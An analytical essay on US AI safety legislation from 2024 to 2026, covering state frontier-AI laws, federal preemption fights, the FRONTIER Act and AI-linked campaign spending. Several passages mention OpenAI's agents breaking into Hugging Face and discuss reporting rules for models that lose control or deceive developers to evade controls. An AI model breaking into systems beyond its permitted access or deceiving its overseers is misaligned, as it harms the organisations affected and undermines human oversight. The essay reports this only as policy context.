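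A New York governor can get a bill changed after it passes through a "chapter amendment", in which the governor agrees to sign the bill if legislators promise to pass a second one amending it. No law makes them keep the promise, but no legislature has broken it. Hochul has used the procedure for about one bill in seven, more than any of her predecessors, according to MultiState. It puts a bill's sponsors in a weak position, because they have already won their votes and have only the governor left to bargain with.

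Bores and Gounardes got some of what they wanted. City & State New York (2025) reports that talks seemed to have stalled before legislative leaders strengthened Hochul's proposal. Hochul signed the act on 19 December. The follow-up law of March 2026 narrowed the range of developers covered, lowered the fines and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

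The sponsors' announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), calls the act "nation-leading" and celebrates a victory over millions of dollars in lobbying. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King thinks the act goes no further in substance than California's SB 53. That is closer to the truth, though the sponsors did preserve the 72-hour deadline, while California allows 15 days. The 12 extra days could matter a great deal if a model is still out of control when its developer finds out.

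### Illinois brings back audits

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also requires annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state. The audits apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

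OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, the Springfield Business Journal reported. But the auditors check whether a company follows its safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough (ARI's blueprint calls these compliance and adequacy), so the problem arises mainly when a framework is vague.

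The Illinois bill passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The legislature approved it before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, so the break-in can't explain the vote. Company support is a more plausible reason. One frontier developer openly supported California's bill in 2025, and two openly supported Illinois's in 2026. Large developers were also already preparing to meet similar requirements in California and New York, so the main new requirement for them in Illinois was the audit. Pritzker gave another reason when he signed the bill, saying that the federal government was unwilling to act and states had to protect people themselves, StateScoop reported.

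Later in 2026, Newsom signed two California bills on AI assessment, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the same day. OpenAI and Anthropic backed both. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a voluntary system for organisations to assess AI models. These organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for them, according to CIO Dive.

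*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents SB 813 as carrying out one of the expert group's main recommendations. SB 813 does so only partly, because developers can decline to participate. Two years after Bauer-Kahan's committee voted for compulsory audits, California had rules for auditors but still didn't require frontier developers to hire one. The new laws start to fill the gap that TechNet complained about. If California's standards work, Illinois will have a better supply of auditors in 2028, and the next legislature that considers compulsory audits will find it harder to argue that nobody is qualified to do them.

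### Utah and the White House letter

HB 286 had several advantages that the other bills lacked. Its author, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican in a Republican state and had worked at Google. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* reports that he wrote the bill with AI experts and child-safety groups, and that he claimed 90% of Utah voters supported it. That figure deserves some caution because it came from the bill's own campaign. A House committee approved the bill 8–0 on 27 January 2026.

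The bill largely copied SB 53, including its $500 million revenue threshold and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It added a plan to protect children from harm by chatbots and let whistleblowers sue employers who retaliated against them.

On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the majority leader of the state Senate a one-sentence letter, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and gave no legal or practical reason. Administration officials had already urged Fiefia to drop the bill and told him that no change would satisfy them, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, an opinion article that supports the bill. Days after the letter, the House majority leader moved to set the bill aside during a floor debate, and it never got a final vote, as Utah Public Radio reported in *Utah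 AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate, but the Better Utah Institute's legislative record shows it never left the House.

The letter probably stopped the bill. The timing fits, and House Speaker Mike Schultz said afterwards that he understood the administration's concerns. He also said legislators would keep studying the bill, so they may have had doubts of their own. Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, had said that states should regulate AI, but he never had the chance to sign the bill.

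Copying California's SB 53 didn't protect Utah's bill. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, had praised Hochul for bringing New York's law closer to California's, on the grounds that this avoided a patchwork of rules. Utah's bill had much the same text. Advocates who keep a bill modest to disarm opponents assume those opponents care mainly about its contents, which wasn't true of the White House in Utah. Republican voters didn't punish Fiefia for the bill. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the party's primary with 69.5% of the vote, though he may have won for other reasons.

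| Bill | Main backers | Main opponents | Strongest known version | Final version | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security California Action; qualified approval from Anthropic | Trade associations, some members of Congress | Shutdown ability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk, fines tied to training cost | None | Newsom's veto |
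| California SB 53 (2025) | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action; Anthropic from September | Trade associations | Published safety plans, audits from 2030, fines up to $10 million | Published safety plans, 15-day incident reports, fines up to $1 million | Newsom's approval, after the expert report and late cuts |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Bores and Gounardes | Technology companies | Audits, whistleblower protection, fines up to $30 million | Close to SB 53, with 72-hour incident reports and lower fines | Hochul's rewrite |
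| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic, AI safety groups | TechNet, over audits | Annual audits | Close to SB 53, with annual audits and fines up to $3 million | Near-unanimous votes |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | McNerney and Bauer-Kahan; OpenAI and Anthropic | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Voluntary assessments, register of auditors | Newsom's approval |
| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Fiefia, child-safety groups | White House | Safety and child-protection plans, whistleblowers' right to sue | None | House leaders set it aside after the White House letter |

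### Do modest laws lead to stronger ones?

Advocates who accept a weak bill usually hope to improve on it later, and the history of audit requirements gives that hope some support. California and New York both dropped compulsory audits in 2025, and MultiState predicted that safety advocates would try again. Illinois required them the following summer. OpenAI had only weakly supported SB 53 but openly backed the stricter Illinois bill. Sponsors in Illinois could also copy definitions that California and New York had already debated, which let them concentrate on the audit requirement instead of having to win every provision at once.

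Illinois's adoption of audits after SB 53 counts against the fear that legislators will lose interest in AI safety once one state has passed a modest law. It doesn't prove that SB 53 made the audits possible, because Illinois has a different legislature and Pritzker might have signed an audit bill anyway.

The best evidence for the opposite view comes from New York. When Hochul wanted a weaker bill, she could copy SB 53, which another Democratic governor had already signed. Anything stronger than SB 53 looked excessive, and the final law didn't keep the legislature's fines. Without SB 53, Hochul might have vetoed the RAISE Act, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. Even so, the people who write a modest law can't control how it will be used, and a governor under pressure may treat it as a maximum.

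The states have also restored only part of SB 1047. They have brought back audits and raised fines slightly, but none appears to have brought back the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the ability to shut a model down or the checks on customers of computing clusters. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion. Developers may care more about the embarrassment of breaking their word, but they will be embarrassed only if somebody notices. Model Republic claims that Google and OpenAI are already failing to follow SB 53, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

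OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and the incident showed how one of the less noticed cuts could weaken reporting requirements. The break-in harmed a company, but nobody was reported hurt. Under SB 53, a developer has to report a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured. It also has to report any harm that results from a catastrophic risk, and any model that deceives it to get around its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer could argue that none of these rules requires it to report an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have covered any model that acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of serious harm. Lawyers could have disputed that wording too, but it fits the break-in much better.

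Some people who favour a pause conclude from SB 1047 that moderation is pointless. They argue that if companies fought even a bill with no licences and no ban, advocates might as well ask for what they really want. Moderate bills became law over the next two years after their authors cut them further, which weakens that argument. But the cuts were deep enough that some people still make it.

In California in 2025, the realistic alternative to SB 53 was probably no law, because Newsom had shown that he would veto a stronger bill and nobody was close to overriding him. The sponsors were therefore right to accept it. The law has helped other states check whether companies keep their promises, but by late 2026 there was little sign that it had brought any state closer to deciding which models a company may release.

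### Did pause groups have any part in it?

The sponsors of California's SB 1047 and SB 53 were organisations that draft bills and build coalitions. PauseAI, Stop AI, ControlAI and MIRI sponsored neither bill, and none of them appears on the Assembly's lists of registered supporters for SB 1047 (June 2024) or SB 53 (September 2025).

The lists include only organisations that told the committee their position, and the SB 1047 list dates from more than three months before the veto. Activists also urged Californians to phone and email legislators about SB 1047, and the lists don't show how many of the callers wanted a pause.

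The camps also overlapped. The Future of Life Institute is on the list of SB 53's supporters, and it launched its superintelligence statement the month after the hearing. So at least one organisation with radical demands openly supported a modest bill, and Newsom still signed it.

Pause groups could have helped indirectly, by making the bills look mild. Supporters of SB 1047 did stress what it left out. The Assembly committee's analysis notes that the bill neither licenses AI nor bans models above a certain size, and Bengio and colleagues made the same point about licensing. But they seem to have been correcting opponents' claims about the bill, not comparing it with any pause group's demands. If legislators did make that comparison, it wasn't enough for the bill to become law.

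SB 1047 probably did more than calls for a pause to make SB 53 look moderate. The Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", and Anthropic praised it in a letter for avoiding the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". Radical flank effects usually come from another group's demands, but here a failed bill by many of the same people seems to have had a similar effect. SB 1047 was also a more useful comparison than a pause because Newsom had already considered it and knew what SB 53 left out.

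The influence of AI company employees is easier to see than that of the pause groups. The SB 1047 analysis opens with a long quotation from *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter employees published that month. The analysis describes the bill as a way to strengthen companies' weak obligations to share what they know about risks. Both California bills included whistleblower protection. SB 1047 already had it before the letter, so the employees didn't put it there, but they gave legislators a reason to keep it.

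## How did opponents of federal preemption hold together?

Between 2025 and late 2026, the White House and members of Congress proposed several ways to override some or all state AI safety laws. Opponents ranged from Steve Bannon's listeners to consumer groups and AI safety organisations. They stayed together largely because they were defending different state laws against the same threat, and none of them had to give anything up.

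### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money because Republicans were using a fast-track procedure reserved for budget matters.

The best argument for preemption is that companies sell the same AI model in every state, so 50 sets of rules can cost a lot without making anyone much safer. Matt Schruers, who runs the technology trade group CCIA, says some state online safety laws conflict because they require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it. He expects small businesses to suffer most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

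CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out. The argument for preemption was also weaker for the moratorium than for later proposals, because the moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with national ones.

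Preemption would have limited state officials' own authority, and many of them objected. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May, and in late June 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to the Senate majority leader, John Thune. The governors' letter made it hard to dismiss the opposition as a Democratic cause. Bannon also pressured Republican senators by attacking the moratorium on his *War Room* show.

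Child-safety groups had a natural ally in Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had worked for years on a federal bill to protect children online. Her state also had a law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that exempted laws on both subjects. But the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, a condition that would have given companies grounds to challenge almost any of them. Child-safety groups and Bannon attacked the compromise.

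Blackburn abandoned it the next day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole moratorium. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than the 99–1 vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had lost, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Blackburn's change of mind mattered more than most of the 99 votes. Public accounts don't show which of the governors, the child-safety groups, musicians in her state or Bannon's audience did most to persuade her, and she may have concluded for herself that the exemption was too weak. AI safety organisations also opposed the moratorium, but it would be hard to show that it would have survived without them.

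### Pressure without a new law

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025 through the annual defence bill. The letter from more than 250 organisations opposed the attempt, and Congress left preemption out of the bill. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with AI laws that the administration considered "onerous".

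A president can't cancel a state law by order, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued at the time, but lawsuits and lost funding can still make a state hesitate. The Federal Trade Commission added to the pressure in July 2026 by proposing a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

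Colorado had already rewritten its act in May, before any court had ruled on challenges by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have encouraged the change, though Colorado's legislators also disagreed among themselves about the original act. An alliance built to influence senators was poorly placed to help there, because fighting the administration took lawyers and state legislators willing to resist pressure.

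Legislators in other states kept passing AI laws. Connecticut's governor signed a broad one in 2026 after CCIA asked him to veto it. The public also mostly favoured more regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes an Annenberg survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

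### The draft of June 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal safeguards in exchange for preemption. The draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it would have protected whistleblowers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

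In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still have regulated how people used the models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

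ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". ARI had started running ads in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said it did too little to justify overriding the states.

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states sent a letter opposing the three-year freeze. They included Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's failed safety bill. The lawmakers feared that technology companies would "weaponize such a provision in court", Broadband Breakfast reported. This worry was reasonable because it is hard to separate developing a model from using it. A rule that a chatbot must not encourage children to harm themselves is about use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating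 development.

Anton Leicht thought the alliance was making a mistake. In *The Flood*, an essay about political spending on AI, he says the draft's safety gains were real and complains that ARI's advertisements ignored them. One ad ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He asks how many possible co-sponsors such attacks scared away.

The attacks seem to have scared away none of the draft's original backers. Two other Democrats and two other Republicans had joined Trahan and Obernolte in releasing the draft, and all six sponsored the bill that followed, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They were still its only sponsors in early September. Other members may have stayed away because of the advertisements, because they disliked preemption, or because they had no interest in the bill.

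### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The draft was split into 11 bills because it covered so many subjects that it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The bill on catastrophic risk is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts their developers in three tiers. A developer enters a higher tier only if it passes both financial thresholds, which cover the previous three years.

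| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each model it releases; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

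Because both thresholds apply, a laboratory that spent $5 billion on research but had almost no revenue would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents, but nobody would audit it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that a new under secretary of commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them, and predicts that the under secretary's office will be weak and unprepared.

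The annual audit checks only compliance with the framework, as in Illinois. The licensed verifiers have the harder job of deciding whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't give a formula, but one simple method is to multiply each outcome by its probability. If a model would bring $60 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $20 billion and the model would pass. At a 5% chance, the expected damage would be $100 billion and it would fail. The result depends on a probability that nobody can yet measure well.

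Verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless someone could prove wilful misconduct. Without this protection, few organisations might be willing to take the job. Verifiers could still lose their licence if a model they had approved turned out to be unsafe, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

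The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Unlike in Anthropic's draft law, the secretary could act first, and the company could challenge a final order in court afterwards. This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds, which would give companies some protection from improvised restrictions like those of June 2026.

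In some ways the bill is stricter than the state laws it would replace. It would fine developers up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's SB 53. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the sponsors cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days in the draft to 72 hours. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would be more likely than SB 53 to cover something like the Hugging Face break-in.

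In return, states could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this clause targets laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce their general laws on consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The bill would preempt far fewer state laws than the June draft, but it would do so permanently.

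### Praise, objections and OpenAI

Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, liked it for nearly the opposite reason, because he considered it "light-touch". Encode's Nathan Calvin said it was much better than the draft, though important problems remained, and Leicht thought it worth trying to pass. Rep. Lori Trahan's office chose these comments for its *What They're Saying*, so they aren't a fair sample of opinion, but they show that people could support the bill without agreeing on how much regulation AI needs.

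Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft but now backed the bill because the new preemption clause left most other state laws in place (Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *ICYMI*). It gave the sponsors detailed criticism while ARI ran advertisements against preemption. This looks like the division Baron and colleagues modelled, in which one group's pressure makes another's offer more attractive. But Trahan credits the negotiations, and there is no good way to tell how much the advertisements or the 203 state lawmakers contributed.

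ARI welcomed the changes, but in its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that preemption would start immediately, while the new system of verifiers would take years to build. The bill's deadlines partly support this objection. Developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits, so they could have neither state nor federal duties for up to a year. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, praised the bill but also wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready.

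ARI also objected that preemption would never expire, that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, and that it let the company decide whether to release a risky model unless the government stepped in.

The industry was more guarded. TechNet welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" but didn't endorse the bill. Trahan's office quoted no AI developer among the bill's supporters. OpenAI had published its own plan for federal rules two days before the June draft, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI clearly wanted preemption, but public accounts don't show which clauses of the FRONTIER Act it lobbied for or against.

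The Hugging Face break-in gave the sponsors a reason to hurry. In August one of them, Suhas Subramanyam, sought a September committee vote and new language on containing AI systems (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a full House vote in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Meanwhile, 107 House Democrats asked the speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

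### Three demands in September

On 16 September the alliance's advocacy groups told the Senate what they wanted from a federal law. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, made three demands:

- The government, and not AI companies, must set binding and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent evaluators must examine advanced models and how companies develop them, and companies must not be able to opt out.
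- Federal law must be a floor, so that states can add stricter rules.

The 20 organisations that signed the letter had quite different interests. Besides AI safety groups, they included Common Sense Media, which works on children and media, the veterans' group Common Defense, the government reform groups Common Cause and Issue One, and groups such as the Tech Oversight Project that criticise large technology companies. Five people also signed as individuals, including Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns.

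The groups described these demands as the minimum for an acceptable law. They mentioned whistleblower protection and stricter rules on children's chatbots only as other measures that deserved attention. This probably made the letter easier to sign, because signers didn't have to agree on the details of those measures. But it also left child-safety groups with less than they might have asked for alone.

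Encode and Public Knowledge also signed, although both had praised the FRONTIER Act and the bill clearly did not meet the third demand. They may have seen the letter as a way to improve the bill. They could help shape the text by working with the sponsors in July and joining the wider alliance in September, without dropping the demand that united it.

### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November, Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that switched to floor preemption, but she did not release the full text. Politico reported that her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

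Trahan had now adopted the alliance's third demand, though the September letter may not have persuaded her. Democrats had just won control of the next Congress, so she needed Republican votes in the House less and could ask for more. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him.

| Proposal | State laws at risk | Duration | Outcome by early December 2026 |
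|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws | Ten years | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Laws the administration challenges in court | No fixed end | Colorado rewrote its law before a ruling |
| Discussion draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | Three years | Authors split it into 11 bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Disclosure, audit and incident rules for catastrophic risk | Permanent | Not law; Trahan was rewriting it |
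| Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Unconfirmed | No full text |

If the federal law is only a floor, someone has to decide whether a state's law is stricter. Suppose a state gave developers 24 hours to report an incident but covered only fatal incidents. Its deadline would be stricter than the bill's 72 hours, but its scope would be much narrower. A court could keep the whole state law, strike it down or keep only the deadline. A floor would also leave companies with different rules in different states, so those that want a single national rulebook would have much less reason to support the bill.

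At a public debate on 1 December, EPIC's Butler and Utah's Fiefia both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expected some progress but questioned how far it would go. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass by early January, it will lapse and Trahan will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. A bill that the whole alliance supports but Obernolte and every other Republican oppose could therefore pass the House and stall in the Senate.

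### When does a varied coalition help?

Research on lobbying gives some reason to think the alliance's variety was useful. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) studied coalitions on 50 policy issues in five European countries. Coalitions that combined different kinds of interest succeeded more often than coalitions of similar groups on issues that attracted a lot of attention, but less often on issues that attracted little.

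Her explanation is that a varied coalition shows policymakers that a position has broad support, which is more useful when the public is watching. But varied groups also find it harder to work together, and each may be tempted to leave the effort to the others. On an obscure issue, a varied coalition may not be worth the extra trouble.

This fits the fight over preemption fairly well. The moratorium became prominent just before the Senate voted, and a senator who heard the same objection from a Republican governor, a children's charity and Bannon's audience could expect opposition from several groups. It also suggests that a varied coalition will help less with technical questions, such as what an auditor should measure, because few voters will follow them. A smaller group of specialists may do better on those questions.

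Lorenz (2020), in *Prioritized Interests*, studied an earlier stage of lawmaking and found that committees in the US Congress were more likely to take up bills supported by a varied set of interests. He argues that committee leaders have time for only a few bills and treat varied support as a sign that a bill could pass. Diversity can therefore help a coalition advance a bill as well as block one, if its members can agree on which bill to support.

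Neither study can prove that variety caused the success, since a bill that was already likely to pass might attract more kinds of supporter. Both studies are also about ordinary lobbying, in which groups mostly chose their partners. Bannon and the AI safety groups shared an opponent, but it would be a stretch to say they ran a campaign together.

### Can the alliance agree on a bill?

Leicht accepts that the alliance is good at blocking, but he argues in *The Flood* that it has "less substantive consensus" and can't easily change direction. He thinks most of its members, such as unions, child-safety groups and populists, would never accept Congress overriding state laws in exchange for narrow rules on catastrophic risk.

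Blocking a federal law is easier than passing one. For example, three groups might each be defending a state law, one on chatbots, one on automated hiring and one on frontier safety. A ban on all state AI laws would threaten all three groups, and they would all keep their laws if Congress did nothing, so they could oppose the ban without discussing anything else. A federal bill that overrode only frontier safety laws would threaten just the third group, and the other two might not think it worth a fight.

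The alliance did get smaller when it turned to what a federal law should contain. More than 250 organisations, including unions, opposed preemption in November 2025, but only 20 signed the letter the following September, and none of them was a union. This supports Leicht only weakly, because the two letters had different purposes and the organisers may have asked fewer groups to sign the second one.

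His claim is too strong if it means the alliance can't agree on anything positive. Its advocacy groups agreed on mandatory standards and independent evaluation, which go well beyond protecting state laws. Public Knowledge also showed that a member could accept narrow preemption once the bill spared the laws that member cared about most.

But the September demands didn't settle the hardest choices. "Binding standards" could mean detailed rules that a regulator writes, as ARI wants, or minimum requirements for plans that companies write themselves, as in the FRONTIER Act. The groups also avoided Leicht's main test, because a federal floor lets states keep stronger laws. They would face that test if Republicans offered strict federal safety rules in exchange for full preemption of state laws on catastrophic risk.

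The alliance might then divide in a way Leicht didn't predict. Fiefia opposes broad preemption, but he said in the December debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Many child-safety groups could accept that arrangement, but AI safety groups would have to decide whether the federal rules were worth giving up laws they had helped to pass.

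## Did campaign money change the politics of AI regulation?

The two sides of the preemption debate also fought over who would sit in the next Congress. Two rival networks, one with ties to OpenAI's leadership and the other to Anthropic, put more than $100 million into the 2026 elections. The money probably decided few races. It mattered more as a threat to politicians, and the larger network's threat became much weaker after an expensive fight over one House seat in Manhattan.

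### Who paid, and for what

Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. It has a Republican arm, American Mission, and a Democratic one, Think Big. Its leaders present a national framework as a way to beat China and create American jobs, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

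Public First wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, leads it with the Republican Chris Stewart. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's non-profit, Public First Action, which opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. According to WYSU (2026), Anthropic said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while groups with vast resources fought regulation.

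Dario Amodei personally gave Public First another $1 million. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited the use of its own gift for elections. That condition may have made little practical difference. Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs in a single reporting period, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Even if none of that money came from Anthropic, a gift that covers a group's other costs leaves more of its remaining money for campaigns.

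Guardrails Alliance is much smaller and more hostile to the industry. Democratic organisers launched it in June 2026 with support from technology workers. It campaigns for AI safety rules and workers' rights, and against what it sees as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. In July it had less than $400,000 in the bank.

Of the two groups that favour regulation, Public First often helped sitting members of Congress from either party, while Guardrails Alliance mostly attacked candidates. Public First spent more than $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, when a progressive challenged her in the primary. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million each against Jimmy Gomez, a sitting California Democrat, and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican whom Leading the Future supported, according to the Daily Caller News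 Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Both candidates lost. The groups seem to have divided roles, with one rewarding potential allies and the other punishing candidates who seem too close to the industry, though there is no public evidence that they planned this.

### Why the totals differ

NDTV Profit reported that Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. But Stan cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White that shows only $79 million in spending by all AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats.

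The counts cover different kinds of spending. Sledge calculated from federal filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Leading the Future's share was $27.38 million, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. If both figures are right, Public First spent about $23 million on the primaries, little more than a third of what it says it spent altogether. It also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener. Much of the rest may have gone to issue advertising, state races and staff, but the published totals don't break it down.

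| Spending covered | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, all midterm spending | Over $63 million | The group's own figure, in NDTV Profit |
| Leading the Future, all midterm spending | At least $54 million | NDTV Profit |
| All AI super PACs, House and Senate seats | $79 million | White's tracker, in Stan |
| Both networks, primaries | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| Leading the Future, primaries | $27.38 million | UA.News |
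| Leading the Future, general election | About $10 million | WIRED, in Stan |

Leading the Future spent about $37 million on the primary and general elections combined, which also leaves a gap of at least $17 million. More than $2 million of that went on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and so wouldn't appear in a count of congressional seats.

### Why win rates mislead

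Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled when NDTV Profit published these figures, including the Mississippi Senate race, where Leading the Future supported the Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith. A letter from Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, later listed Mississippi among his party's victories, so at most 42 of Leading the Future's candidates won.

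A network can get such a record without changing any result. For example, it might support 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. Even if its money had no effect, on average 38 of the first group and four of the second would win, or 42 out of 48. Leading the Future's list didn't match this example exactly, but it did include many candidates in safe seats.

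Crypto companies have used the same approach. Their main super PAC network, Fairshake, claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

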